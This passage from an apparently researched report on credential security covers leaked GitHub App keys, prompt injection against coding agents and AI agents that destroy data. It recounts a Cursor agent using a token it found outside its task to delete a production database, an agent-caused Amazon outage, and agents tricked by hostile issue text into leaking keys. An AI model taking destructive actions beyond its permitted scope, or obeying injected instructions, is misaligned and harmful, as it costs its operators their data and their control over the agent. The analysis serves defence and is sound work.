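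A malicious step can also steal a temporary credential and use it immediately, or request one itself if its job has permission. The code Microsoft observed requested the temporary credentials that Amazon's machines provide to programs running on them.

Most of the work is in the setup, when somebody has to create a role for each kind of job and write a rule for which jobs may use it. If the rule accepts any branch of a repository, anyone who can push a branch there may be able to obtain the credentials. Some outside services accept only a stored token, and those tokens still need an owner and an expiry date.

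### A scan job with nothing worth stealing

A simpler protection is to run the scanner in a job that has no deployment secrets. StepSecurity counted 40 repositories that ran malicious code without exposing any added secrets, which shows how well this works. Unlike pinning, it doesn't depend on knowing which versions are safe, and it would have limited the harm from the false version of Trivy itself.

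StepSecurity also tested which secrets a job loads. It made all of a repository's and an organisation's secrets available to a workflow that referred to only one of them. According to Sharma, the malicious code found that secret and the job's own GitHub token, but none of the others. A team can therefore protect a deployment key by moving every reference to it into a separate job, without removing the key from GitHub.

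This separation makes the workflow longer, because the build job has to store the finished image and the scan job has to fetch it. If the image is private, the scan job needs a credential to fetch it, which should be read-only. The deployment job must then wait for the scan and install exactly the image that passed. An organisation that uses its own machines must also run the jobs on separate ones, or the scanner may find what the deployment job left on the disk. Microsoft recommends a fresh machine for each job, which takes time to start and has to download its tools again.

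### Revoking everything at once

None of these user-side measures would have kept the attacker out of Aqua's repositories. To do that, Aqua needed to revoke every exposed credential before issuing any replacements, the order that Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* recommends.

Suppose an attacker has stolen two tokens, one for publishing releases and one for editing workflows. On Monday the staff replace the publishing token and store the new one as a secret, but they don't replace the workflow token until Wednesday. On Tuesday the attacker can use the workflow token to run a job that reads the new publishing token, and can then keep publishing after Wednesday. If the staff had revoked both tokens on Monday before creating new ones, the attacker could not have read the replacement.

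Revoking credentials simultaneously also stops legitimate work. Every job that uses a revoked credential fails until somebody installs a new one, which may delay releases and security fixes. One of Aqua's scheduled jobs stopped working for about 36 hours after a single token was changed. The staff also need a complete list of what the attacker could have reached, including credentials for services outside GitHub. On 20 March, the day after the second attack, Proulx pointed out that Aqua had still not replaced its package-signing key, which dated from 2019.

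A widely shared token makes this decision harder. Revoking a token that 33 workflows depend on can interrupt all of them, so staff have a strong reason to replace it gradually. If each repository had had its own token, someone who stole one could not have used it to move between Trivy, trivy-action and setup-trivy. Aqua could also have revoked a single token with much less disruption, but it would have had more tokens to track and renew. A GitHub App would have avoided most of that work, although Aqua would have had to protect the App's private key.

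## CodeRabbit: one key for a million repositories

In January 2025, a security researcher with a free trial account obtained the private key of a GitHub App run by CodeRabbit, a service that uses AI to review pull requests. The key gave access to the repositories of every customer who had installed the App.

### From the private key to a token

A company offering an App registers it with GitHub, lists the permissions the App needs and generates a private key. GitHub keeps only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The owner of the online shop's repositories then installs the App, selects the repositories the App may use and accepts the permissions.

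When the App has work to do for the shop, its server writes a short statement containing the App's identity and an expiry time. The server signs the statement with the private key and sends it to GitHub with the shop's installation number. GitHub checks the signature and returns an installation token, which the server uses to read code or post comments.

The server can request a narrower token by listing up to 500 repositories and choosing among the permissions that the owner granted. If the request lists no repositories or permissions, the token covers everything in the installation. Workflow tokens under GitHub's old default were also broad unless the developer added optional lines to restrict them.

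| Credential | What it gives access to | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | Every account that has installed the App | No expiry |
| Signed statement | A new token for any installation | At most 10 minutes |
| Installation token | One installation, or part of it | 1 hour |

The ten-minute limit comes from GitHub's *About JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)*, which describes the format of the signed statement.

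### What the code checker could read

CodeRabbit reviews a proposed change with a language model and also runs conventional code checkers on it. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) describes testing the service for the company Kudelski Security. He gave the App access to his own private repository and opened a pull request there. One of the checkers, RuboCop, examines Ruby programs and can load extensions from the repository it is checking. A customer could therefore supply code that CodeRabbit's server would run.

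CodeRabbit had a sandbox, an isolated environment for such tools, but RuboCop was running outside it. Amiet's code ran on a production server, in a process whose environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) included the App's private key. The variables also held a database password, a GitLab token and keys for the companies that supplied CodeRabbit's language models, and RuboCop needed none of these credentials to check a Ruby file.

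While this code was running, CodeRabbit posted a review of the same pull request, warning of a critical security risk. The warning was correct, but it did not affect whether the server ran the code.

Amiet doubts that a company can block every way of running code through dozens of tools that keep changing. He recommends assuming that hostile code will run and isolating the tools in an environment with no secrets and, where possible, no internet access.

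### How far the key reached

CodeRabbit's App could write to code, issues, pull requests and commit statuses. It could also read workflow runs, checks, discussions, lists of organisation members and basic repository data. Someone with the key could have copied private code, changed a project's history or replaced the files users download from its releases.

The App didn't have permission to edit workflow files, so GitHub would have rejected any push it made that changed one. This limit was useful, but workflows often run scripts stored elsewhere in the repository. An intruder might have reached a workflow's secrets by changing one of those scripts.

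The title of Amiet's article claims write access to a million repositories. He confirmed that his code ran on the server and that the key worked, but tried the key on only a couple of installations to avoid disrupting the service. He also listed the private repositories in CodeRabbit's own organisation. He inferred that the key would work for the other customers too, which is a safe inference because GitHub warns that an App's private key "grants access to every account that the app is installed on".

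The number of repositories is less certain. Amiet took the figure of one million from CodeRabbit's website and did not count the repositories himself. He noted that it probably included repositories on GitLab and on customers' own servers, which the GitHub key couldn't access. When he wrote the article, the App had more than 80,000 installations, each covering at least one repository. A million repositories on GitHub alone would require an average of about 12 per installation, which is plausible because an owner can give the App access to every repository in an organisation.

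### Why each grant looked modest

The online shop's owner would have seen a short list of ordinary permissions for a few repositories. The list wouldn't have shown how many other accounts depended on the same key, or which of CodeRabbit's programs could read it. The Trivy service account gave access to one company's open-source projects, while CodeRabbit's key gave access to the private code of thousands of unrelated companies. An attacker needed only a trial account, with no connection to those companies.

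Relying on one vendor may not increase each customer's risk, but it means that customers are exposed at the same time. Suppose 80,000 teams each run their own review bot, and each has a 1% chance of losing its credential in a given year. On average, about 800 teams will lose one each year. If they all use one vendor with the same 1% chance, the average is still 800, but it comes from a 1% chance each year that all 80,000 are exposed at once. A specialist vendor may protect its key better than an ordinary team would, but the key is also worth far more to an attacker, and customers can do little to check how the vendor stores it.

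Short-lived tokens offered no protection, because a thief with the key could create more. Amiet writes that an installation token lasts at most ten minutes, but GitHub gives it an hour; ten minutes appears to be the limit on the signed statement. Narrow tokens wouldn't have helped either, because the thief decides how much access to request. GitHub's private keys never expire, so the thief keeps this access until the operator deletes the key.

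A customer's own settings could still have limited the damage. The thief couldn't have opened repositories that the owner had left out of the installation, and a branch rule could have stopped the App from writing directly to the main branch.

### What CodeRabbit changed

According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company switched off RuboCop within an hour of Amiet's report, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within 12 hours. An audit found no other service outside the sandbox, and CodeRabbit added an automatic check to ensure that services stay inside it. Amiet confirms that the company replied on 24 January, the day of his report, and praises its response.

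CodeRabbit announced that no customer data "was accessed", but the investigation it describes found no evidence of access, which is a weaker claim. The company does not say how long RuboCop had been running outside the sandbox. Replacing the key would have shut out anyone who had copied it earlier, but would not have recovered any code they had already taken.

*Our security posture* (Gill, Khanna and Loker, 2025) describes CodeRabbit's design as of September 2025. Each review runs in its own container, which holds a short-lived token for one repository and no other credentials. The container can't reach CodeRabbit's internal services. These are CodeRabbit's own claims, and the document mentions outside testers but doesn't give their results.

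If the description is accurate, a repeat of Amiet's test would produce only a token for his own repository, which protects customers from each other. A public repository still faces some risk because a stranger can open a pull request. If the stranger's code ran in the sandbox, it could use that repository's token. Gill and colleagues write that an intruder would find "nothing of value", but this depends on whether the token allows writing to the repository, which they do not specify. Downloading code for a review requires only read access.

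### Qodo's administrator key

Qodo Merge Pro, a rival review App with more than 15,000 installations, also had write access to its customers' code. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) reports that Amiet obtained an Amazon cloud key with full administrator rights from the service in April 2025. Qodo released a fix the next day but didn't replace the key. That September, Amiet found another weakness that exposed the same key, which still worked. This time he could also run code on the App's production server.

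Qodo then replaced the key and told Amiet that it belonged to a development environment with no customer data. He pointed out that some machines and stored secrets had "prod" in their names, and Qodo replied that they were misnamed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Amiet argues that it makes little difference to customers, because an intruder on the production server could have reached their repositories without the cloud key. He does not report testing this on a customer's repository. Qodo's *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* reports no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness.

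Qodo's open-source version is the same kind of tool, but it works without a central key. Customers can run it in their own GitHub workflows, where it uses a workflow token. In 2024, Amiet found a way to steal that token, which could write to the repository under the default settings. But each theft gave access to only one repository, so an attacker would have had to target projects one at a time.

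### Signing without holding the key

GitHub advises App operators to keep the private key in a key vault, a service that can sign with a key but never reveals it. Wilcox (2026) describes how his team at Microsoft does this in *Protect your GitHub App private keys with Azure Key Vault*. The App's server writes the statement and sends it to the vault, which returns a signature. The server needs permission to sign with the key but not to read it, so an intruder on the server can't steal the key.

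An intruder who controlled the server could still get signatures from the vault and use them to obtain tokens for any customer. The program that requests signatures should therefore run separately from the programs that handle customers' code. For each review, it could check which repository the pull request came from, obtain a read-only token for that repository, and pass only the token to the sandbox. An intruder in the sandbox then could not request a token for any other repository.

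In the Hacker News discussion that spiridow (2025) started about Amiet's article, a CodeRabbit employee wrote that the company kept its GitHub key in a cloud provider's key vault. The key may still have left the vault, because a vault can also store a key as an ordinary secret, which a program fetches and holds in its own memory. Wilcox warns against using a vault that way.

Wilcox writes that many teams still load the key directly, and that many tutorials teach this method because it is the simplest. GitHub's JavaScript library for Apps had no clean way to use a vault until he contributed one. Requesting a new token for every review also makes an App slower, and GitHub recommends reusing tokens until they expire. Operators also still needed a private key in March 2026, because GitHub offered Apps nothing like the keyless exchange that gives workflow jobs temporary cloud credentials.

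### Whether a reviewer needs to write

A tool that only reviews code needs to read it and post comments, so it doesn't need write access to it. For example, accessiBe's *What GitHub permissions does accessFlow Code Agent require?* describes an accessibility reviewer that can write to pull requests, issues and checks but can only read the repository's contents. It posts suggested changes, and a person decides whether to apply them.

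CodeRabbit requests more permissions because it also repairs code. CodeRabbit's *Finishing Touches* lists tasks such as fixing problems found in a review or repairing a failed build. The service delivers the result as a new commit or a separate pull request. Participants in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that GitHub offers no permission that limits writing to pull request branches. An App therefore needs write access to all the repository's contents to add one commit to a pull request, and each customer has to protect the main branch with a branch rule.

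Sentry's *GitHub App Write Access FAQ* gives the same reason for adding write access to Sentry's App: the App needs to create branches for proposed fixes. Sentry says it has "no intention" of changing code without a pull request. That reasonably answers worries about Sentry's own conduct, but someone who stole the App's key could ignore it.

CodeRabbit's permissions have grown since Amiet's test. In May 2026, CodeRabbit's *GitHub* still listed no write access to workflow files. By late November, CodeRabbit was requesting it so that its agents could repair or create workflows when a user asked. The company says an installation used only for reviews never uses this permission. But someone with a stolen key could use it in every installation where the owner had accepted the change, which the permissions in January 2025 did not allow. Existing customers can delay accepting the change, but CodeRabbit's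 *Upgrading permissions* says some features may not work until they accept.

A vendor could register two Apps with different private keys, one for commenting on code and one for committing it. Customers who only wanted reviews would install just the first, which can read code and comment on it. Aikido has a separate App for its automatic fixes. Customers who want both services would have more to set up. The vendor would also have to store the two keys in different places, or one break-in could expose both.

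Another option is to keep one App and request a token with write access only when a user asks for a repair. Extra CODEOWNERS, a small App that checks approvals, already omits one of its granted permissions from its working tokens, according to its *GitHub permissions and webhook events*. This approach limits the harm from a stolen token and needs no second installation, but it doesn't limit the harm from a stolen key.

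The vendor could also leave all changes to the repository to the customer. GitHub attaches suggested fixes to some review comments, and a developer can read and then commit them. This works well for small corrections, but a repair that spans many files is easier to test as a finished branch. For automated work, GitHub has a workflow system that gives the agent read-only access by default and uses a separate job to carry out permitted writes. The extra job takes time, and somebody has to decide in advance which kinds of writes to allow.

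According to CodeRabbit (2026), a user needs only explicit read access, not write access, to submit an approval under GitHub's optional limits on reviews. Releasebot's *CodeRabbit Release Notes* (2026), an outside copy of the company's announcements, describes a feature that approves routine pull requests and, on some plans, a rule that can then merge them. If a repository accepts the App's approval in place of a person's, and the App can also write code, someone with one stolen key could both write a change and approve it. An owner who turns on automatic approval can prevent this by requiring a person to approve any change the App has written.

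## PocketOS and Railway: a found token that could delete production data

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was working on a problem in a test environment when it found a token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to make the deletion. Nobody had stolen a credential or sent the agent a hostile instruction.

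PocketOS hosted its software and data with a company called Railway. A Railway project can have several environments, usually including staging, where developers try out changes, and production, which serves real users. The data sits on volumes, which are disks that keep their contents when a program restarts. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

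Most of what is known comes from two interested parties. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave his side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on X the day after the deletion. Railway's side comes mainly from *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, published three days later.

### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

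According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume. It looked for a token that Railway's API (the interface programs use to control the service) would accept, and found one in an unrelated file. One request with that token deleted the production volume in nine seconds. Abdelwahab confirms that the token was on the user's machine and that the API treated the request like one from any build job.

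The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday.

The two sides agree about the request itself but describe much of the rest differently:

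| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the token | Adding and removing web domains | Not stated, but narrower than the token's scope |
| Scope of the token | Everything, because Railway offered no way to limit it | Everything in the account, although narrower types existed |
| Backups | In the same volume, and deleted with it | Hidden from the customer by the deletion, with further copies kept off-site |
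| Recovery | No answer after more than 30 hours | Complete, within 30 minutes of contact with Crane |

Each side has a point about the backups. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" on the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails. But Railway concedes in *Changelog #0288* that a volume deleted through the API had "no recovery path", so a customer could get the data back only if Railway's staff stepped in.

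The two accounts of the recovery time differ mostly in their starting points. Crane wrote that he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion and still had no definite answer more than 30 hours later. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes both men as saying the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper got involved. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported an apparently full recovery.

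### Railway's four levels of credential

Railway's *Public API* describes what each type of credential can reach. Abdelwahab lists the same four types, so they already existed in April.

| Credential | What it reaches | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can do, in every workspace | No, this was the type the agent found |
| Workspace token | All resources in one workspace | Not if it covered the workspace with the production volume |
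| Project token | One environment in one project | Yes, if issued for staging |
| OAuth token | Whatever the user approved | Only if the approval left out deleting that volume |

Crane was therefore wrong that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one environment. A project token for staging would have stopped the deletion, because Railway would have rejected its use on production.

This might not have suited the token's purpose. PocketOS wanted to manage web domains, and the domains its customers used presumably belonged to production, so a project token for that job would have needed access to production. Railway's documentation describes no way to restrict a project token to particular operations, so a token that could add a domain could probably also delete the database's volume. PocketOS lacked the option of a token that could only change domains. Crane's complaint holds on this point,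 at least for the three types of token that users create themselves.

PocketOS ended up with the broadest type of token partly because it was the easiest to create. A user who selects "No workspace" on Railway's account settings page gets an account token, while project tokens are in each project's settings. Abdelwahab admits that the process didn't make the right choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" produced too much access. Crane says he saw no warning and would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. GitHub's classic tokens also appeal to users because they are easy to create.

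### A credential that nobody gave the agent

Some readers blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Information Age quotes Crane's reply, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Cooper, however, said the agent had been "granted" a token with full permissions.

Crane is right about the agent's permissions, since nobody had assigned it this token. But Cooper describes the agent's authority more accurately. The agent ran on a developer's machine, where it could read files and send requests over the internet, so every usable token in those files added to what it could do. Railway could not tell that this token had been meant for other work.

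A team therefore has to choose carefully which credentials to give an agent and also know which others it can read, including those in old scripts, configuration files and settings left behind by other tools. The malicious version of Trivy searched organisations' machines for such credentials. At PocketOS, an agent found one while trying to complete its task.

ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview in which Crane shared his screen, reports that the token was not in a secrets manager, a program that stores credentials and releases them on request. Using one would have kept the token out of the file. But if a developer has unlocked the secrets manager for a working session, an agent in that session may be able to request credentials too. It is safer to run the agent in a container or under a separate user account that can open only its project's files.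 This is slower because the developer has to supply anything else the agent needs.

ServiceNow writes that PocketOS's infrastructure did not separate staging from production. Railway does separate environments, and an administrator can hide a restricted environment's settings and logs from other members. But an account token has its owner's permissions in every environment, so this separation did not stop the request. A company can strengthen the separation by keeping production in a separate account and never storing that account's credentials on machines where agents work.

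### Written rules are not permission limits

PocketOS had given the agent written rules. The agent later quoted one that prohibited destructive commands in Git, the program that records changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a Git command, so the rule's wording didn't strictly cover it. ServiceNow, whose interviewer saw the project's rules file, describes a wider ban on destructive commands.

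Even a perfectly worded rule reaches the model as text, alongside the task and the contents of files. It makes some actions less likely but does not limit the model's permissions. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". Railway's API never received the rule and carried out the deletion because the token allowed it. If the token hadn't allowed deletion, the API would have returned an error regardless of what the model had read or how it had interpreted it.

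Rules are still worth writing because they can cover behavior that a token's permissions can't, such as weakening a test to make it pass. But a rule that nearly always works can still fail over many tasks. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of following a rule each time it could break it, and these situations are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 situations is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. How much damage that breach does depends on what the agent's credentials allow.

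### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the rules and said it had broken every one. It said it had "guessed" that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not read Railway's documentation first. Crane presented this as a confession, and many reports repeated it.

Some security experts also treated the reply as an explanation. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls it "revealing" and concludes from it that the cause was a failure of access control, not a hallucination. That conclusion is reasonable, but the token's scope and the missing delay are enough to support it without the confession.

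The reply is weak evidence of what caused the model's action. The model wrote it after the deletion, in answer to a question that invited it to explain a mistake. A language model can write a fluent admission from the rules and the known outcome, whether the cause was a false belief about staging, a neglected rule or something else. ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane whether the reply came from the original session or a new one, but the article doesn't include his answer. In a new session, the model might have had little information beyond Crane's description.

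ServiceNow warns that such an explanation may have no causal connection to what happened, yet in the same article it takes the reply as proof that the model "understood the rules". If the reply can't show why the agent acted, it also can't show what the model understood at the time.

An investigator could check the statement that the agent never looked at Railway's documentation against the session log, which is better evidence because it can show which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, in order. The log doesn't show why the model chose one command over another. A single incident is also weak evidence of how often agents use a stronger credential than they need. Researchers have to measure that in experiments.

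### Making deletion reversible

Before the incident, Railway waited 48 hours to erase a volume deleted from its dashboard, and the user could cancel during that time, but its API erased volumes immediately. Within days of the incident, Railway added the same 48-hour delay to the API. It also delayed deleting the backups, so that they don't disappear from the customer's view along with the volume. Abdelwahab also promised a clearer process for creating tokens.

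For agents, Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which connects them to Railway through a widely used standard, the Model Context Protocol. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use. The agent then gets short-lived tokens that don't have to be stored on disk, which addresses the problem of the forgotten token in a file. Crane says Railway was already promoting the server the day before the deletion, so it was not strictly a fix. Choosing a whole project may still give an agent access to both staging and production. Abdelwahab also claims that the server's fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That is too strong, because an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use.

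The 48-hour delay gives time to undo a deletion, but the same agent with the same token could still delete the volume and take PocketOS offline. Crane could then cancel the deletion without waiting for Railway's staff. A narrower token would have prevented the outage too, but such a token blocks only the operations that somebody thought to exclude.

A delay helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane noticed within minutes. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday and nobody checks until Monday morning, the 48 hours will have ended on Sunday afternoon. The delay also doesn't protect against someone copying data, or against damage to data inside a volume that still exists. In August 2026, a Railway customer reported missing records in the forum post *I dont see my data* (theginto, 2026). The reply suggested that the application might have reset or overwritten its own database,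 and said Railway could not recover data after a reset or overwrite. The customer denied that either had happened. The reply recommended a more expensive plan with backups that can restore a database to an earlier moment.

Crane proposed a stricter measure: requiring a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to a person. This would prevent the deletion rather than just limit the damage. But Abdelwahab points out that build jobs rely on the API acting as soon as it has checked the token, and nobody is there to answer a text message when a job removes temporary volumes at night. A delay lets these jobs continue. A company could combine the two measures by requiring confirmation only for production volumes.

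Backup companies see a market in undoing agents' mistakes. In *Rubrik Tests ‘Undo Button’ for Malfunctioning AI Agents*, McLaughlin describes vendors adapting tools first built for recovery after cyberattacks and natural disasters. He cites an earlier case in which a service from Replit, an AI coding company, deleted the contents of a customer's database without permission.

### The dispute over blame

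Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He argued that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands and that Railway let one request destroy a business's data. In *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, the blogger genxjamerican (2026) accepts much of this but objects that Crane left himself out of the blame. The title recalls a line in a 1979 IBM training manual that a computer can never be held accountable.

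Railway accepted part of the responsibility. Abdelwahab acknowledges the confusing token process and the missing delay, but writes that the agent chose deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. O'Reilly argues that AI amplified existing problems rather than causing them. A commentary on Mondaq finds fault on both sides, including an agent configuration that didn't require a person to approve irreversible commands. ServiceNow blames the use of separate tools with nothing supervising them as a whole, and sells a product meant to provide that supervision.

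These positions are mostly compatible, because several parties could each have prevented the loss. PocketOS could have kept the token off the machine and stored a recent backup with another provider. Cursor could have refused to send the request without approval, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. The agent chose the action, and a more cautious model might have stopped to ask, but a model's caution is the hardest of these safeguards to guarantee, and the others would have worked whatever the model did. Railway was probably in the best position to act, since one change to its API protected every customer, while a customer who removes old tokens protects only itself. Customers are still responsible for removing them, especially since the next service they use may not delay deletions.

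### Amazon's Kiro outage

A similar argument followed an outage at AWS in December 2025. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to change a system that customers use to track their cloud costs. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Employees said Amazon treated such tools as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions, and that the changes had not required a second person's approval.

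Amazon confirmed the outage but blamed a misconfigured role, which it called user error and "not AI". It said the outage affected only the cost service in one of its 39 regions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson also confirmed to Reuters that the outage had hit a cost-management feature. Amazon didn't deny that Kiro was involved, but called its involvement a "coincidence". The claims about the outage's duration and the agent's choice to delete the environment come from the Financial Times' unnamed sources.

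Employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon tool had caused a second, earlier outage. Amazon first replied that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon is right that the role allowed too much, since an engineer with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. Gizmodo answers that although a person could have made the error, an agent did. Both can be true, because permissions determine which errors are possible and the agent affects how likely they are. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures that would let anyone check.

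The two cases also differ in how the agent got its authority. Kiro got it from an engineer whose role was broader than expected, while the agent at PocketOS found a token that nobody had meant it to use. Amazon then required peer review for access to production. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of a lock that needs two keys, and it works whether an engineer or an agent makes the first mistake. Peer review would have helped PocketOS only if Railway's API had enforced it, because the agent never went through a process in which a colleague could object.

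### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera researchers Halamish and Tokarev (2026), draws on 7,246 public records dated from September 2023 to May 2026, from sources including the AI Incident Database, the security press and online discussions. The researchers used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified cases that mattered to companies, and in 188 of these an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker. Cyera sells software for protecting companies' data and controlling their AI agents, so it benefits if customers think such incidents are common.

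The collection shows that incidents like the one at PocketOS have happened repeatedly. Its largest group consists of 65 cases in which an agent deleted data, code or cloud resources, and most of these involved coding agents working without a confirmation step. But some entries rest on one user's complaint, such as a report that Claude Code deleted much of a Windows disk while its owner was away for about 40 minutes.

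The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, for a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway says it recovered everything and Crane announced the recovery himself. If they got such a well-known case wrong, they may have made similar errors in lesser-known ones.

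Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible, but people may also have become more likely to report such failures. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed in the same period, so the collection can't show whether the risk per task has risen. Halamish and Tokarev believe that companies keep many incidents quiet, which would make the true number higher than their count.

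## Coding agents that strangers can address

Nobody had sent the agent at PocketOS a hostile instruction, but many other agents work where anyone can send them one. In a public GitHub repository, anybody with a free account can open an issue (a post that reports a bug or asks a question) or comment on someone else's. Some projects let an agent read and sort these posts, answer questions and review proposed code, which saves the maintainers hours of repetitive work. But the agent runs in a workflow, so it reads strangers' text while holding credentials that the strangers don't have.

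*GitInject* (2026), a paper on prompt injection in such workflows, lists what these agents read and what they can do. They read issues, pull request descriptions, code comments in outside libraries, and web pages they look up during a task. They hold the workflow's token, run commands on its machine, and post comments that every contributor can see. In some configurations they can also start further workflows.

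### A stranger's question and the shop's token

Suppose the online shop publishes a checkout plugin in a public repository and keeps its pricing code in a private one. It sets up an agent to answer issues about the plugin, with a token that can read both repositories because some answers depend on the pricing code. A customer asks which versions support gift cards, and the agent looks it up and replies. Then a stranger opens an issue asking for a file in the private repository. GitHub would refuse a direct request from the stranger, but it returns the file when the agent requests it with the shop's valid token.

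The agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It uses its own authority to fetch a file for a stranger, and nobody checks whether the stranger may see it. GitHub can't check, because the agent's request for the file doesn't identify who wrote the issue. The model can't check reliably either, because much of its information about the stranger comes from text the stranger wrote. The check therefore has to happen in the harness, the program that turns the model's output into actions and decides which are allowed.

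A harness could limit each run to what the author of the issue is allowed to do. GitHub already applies a similar limit when an App acts on behalf of a user. For a stranger's issue, the agent could then read only public repositories. It is harder to choose whose permissions to apply when a task involves text from several people. If a maintainer asks the agent to summarise a discussion with 30 comments, one of them may come from a stranger. The maintainer is allowed to read the private code, but the stranger's comment can influence what the agent does with it. To be safe, the harness would have to apply the stranger's permissions, and the maintainer would lose the agent's help with private code for that task.

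GitHub's restrictions on pull requests from forks do little to protect a workflow that runs an agent in response to issues. An issue doesn't come from a fork, so a job it starts gets the usual token and any secrets the workflow file refers to. The outsider doesn't need to get any code to run, because the agent only has to read a sentence in the issue and act on it.

### Three vendors' agents in April 2026

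In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack of this kind, which he had found with help from Johns Hopkins University researchers Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, all running in GitHub workflows. Anthropic's tool looks for security weaknesses in proposed code, so it has to read material from people the repository's owner has no reason to trust.

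VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* reports that hostile text could be in a pull request title, an issue body or a comment. It reproduces a workflow log showing the theft of an API key, which Claude Code revealed after being misdirected.

All three vendors paid the researchers a reward, according to VibecodedThis, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They had some reason not to, since a CVE works best when a new version removes the fault, and no known update makes a language model immune to prompt injection. But an advisory can also warn about an unsafe configuration. Without one, a team that set up its workflow months earlier might not have learned that its agent could reveal a key to anyone who opened a pull request.

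### Why the limit has to be in the harness

Improving the prompt, for example by telling the agent to ignore any instructions it finds in issues, probably stops some attacks. But which text the agent follows still depends on the model, so an attacker can keep rewording an issue until the model follows it. Written rules in a public repository therefore have to work against people searching for a phrase that defeats them, as well as against the agent's own mistakes, which were all the rules at PocketOS had to prevent.

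GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the security design of GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that compiles a developer's ordinary-language description of a task into a normal workflow. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use, so the limits on the agent have to be in the harness.

GitHub therefore tries to run the agent without any secrets. The agent works in its own container, and a firewall restricts which internet addresses it can reach. It still has to send requests to the company that supplies its model, which requires a key. A separate program, the API proxy, holds the key and forwards these requests without giving the agent the key. Another program, the gateway, holds the credentials for services that the agent reaches through MCP, the standard that Railway also uses to connect agents.

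The container also limits which of the machine's files the agent can see. The agent needs the compilers and other tools installed on the machine, so GitHub lets it read the file system but covers selected folders with empty ones. If a token like the one an agent found at PocketOS were in a covered folder, this agent could not read it. GitHub admits that this is a trade-off, because coding work needs broad access and each restriction can make the agent less useful.

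### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A harness can enforce limits, but its owner has to decide which ones to set. Under a test that the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta, an agent is in danger when it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison applies the test to an attack that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner found on GitHub's MCP server. A user's agent read a hostile issue in a public repository and revealed private information about the user. Removing any one of the three conditions would have prevented the leak.

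Meta published a broader version, the "Rule of Two", in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does.

Willison's test concerns the theft of data, while Meta's rule also covers damage. The two give different answers for an agent that can change important code but has no secrets to reveal:

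| Agent | Willison's three conditions | Meta's three properties |
|---|---|---|
| Reads strangers' issues and public code, and adds labels | Two at most, because it has no private data | Two |
| Reads strangers' pull requests and can change the main version of a public project | Two at most, because it has no private data | All three |
| Reads strangers' issues and private code, and posts public comments | All three | All three |
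| Reads only trusted text, and holds a token that can delete production data | Two at most, because no hostile text reaches it | Two |

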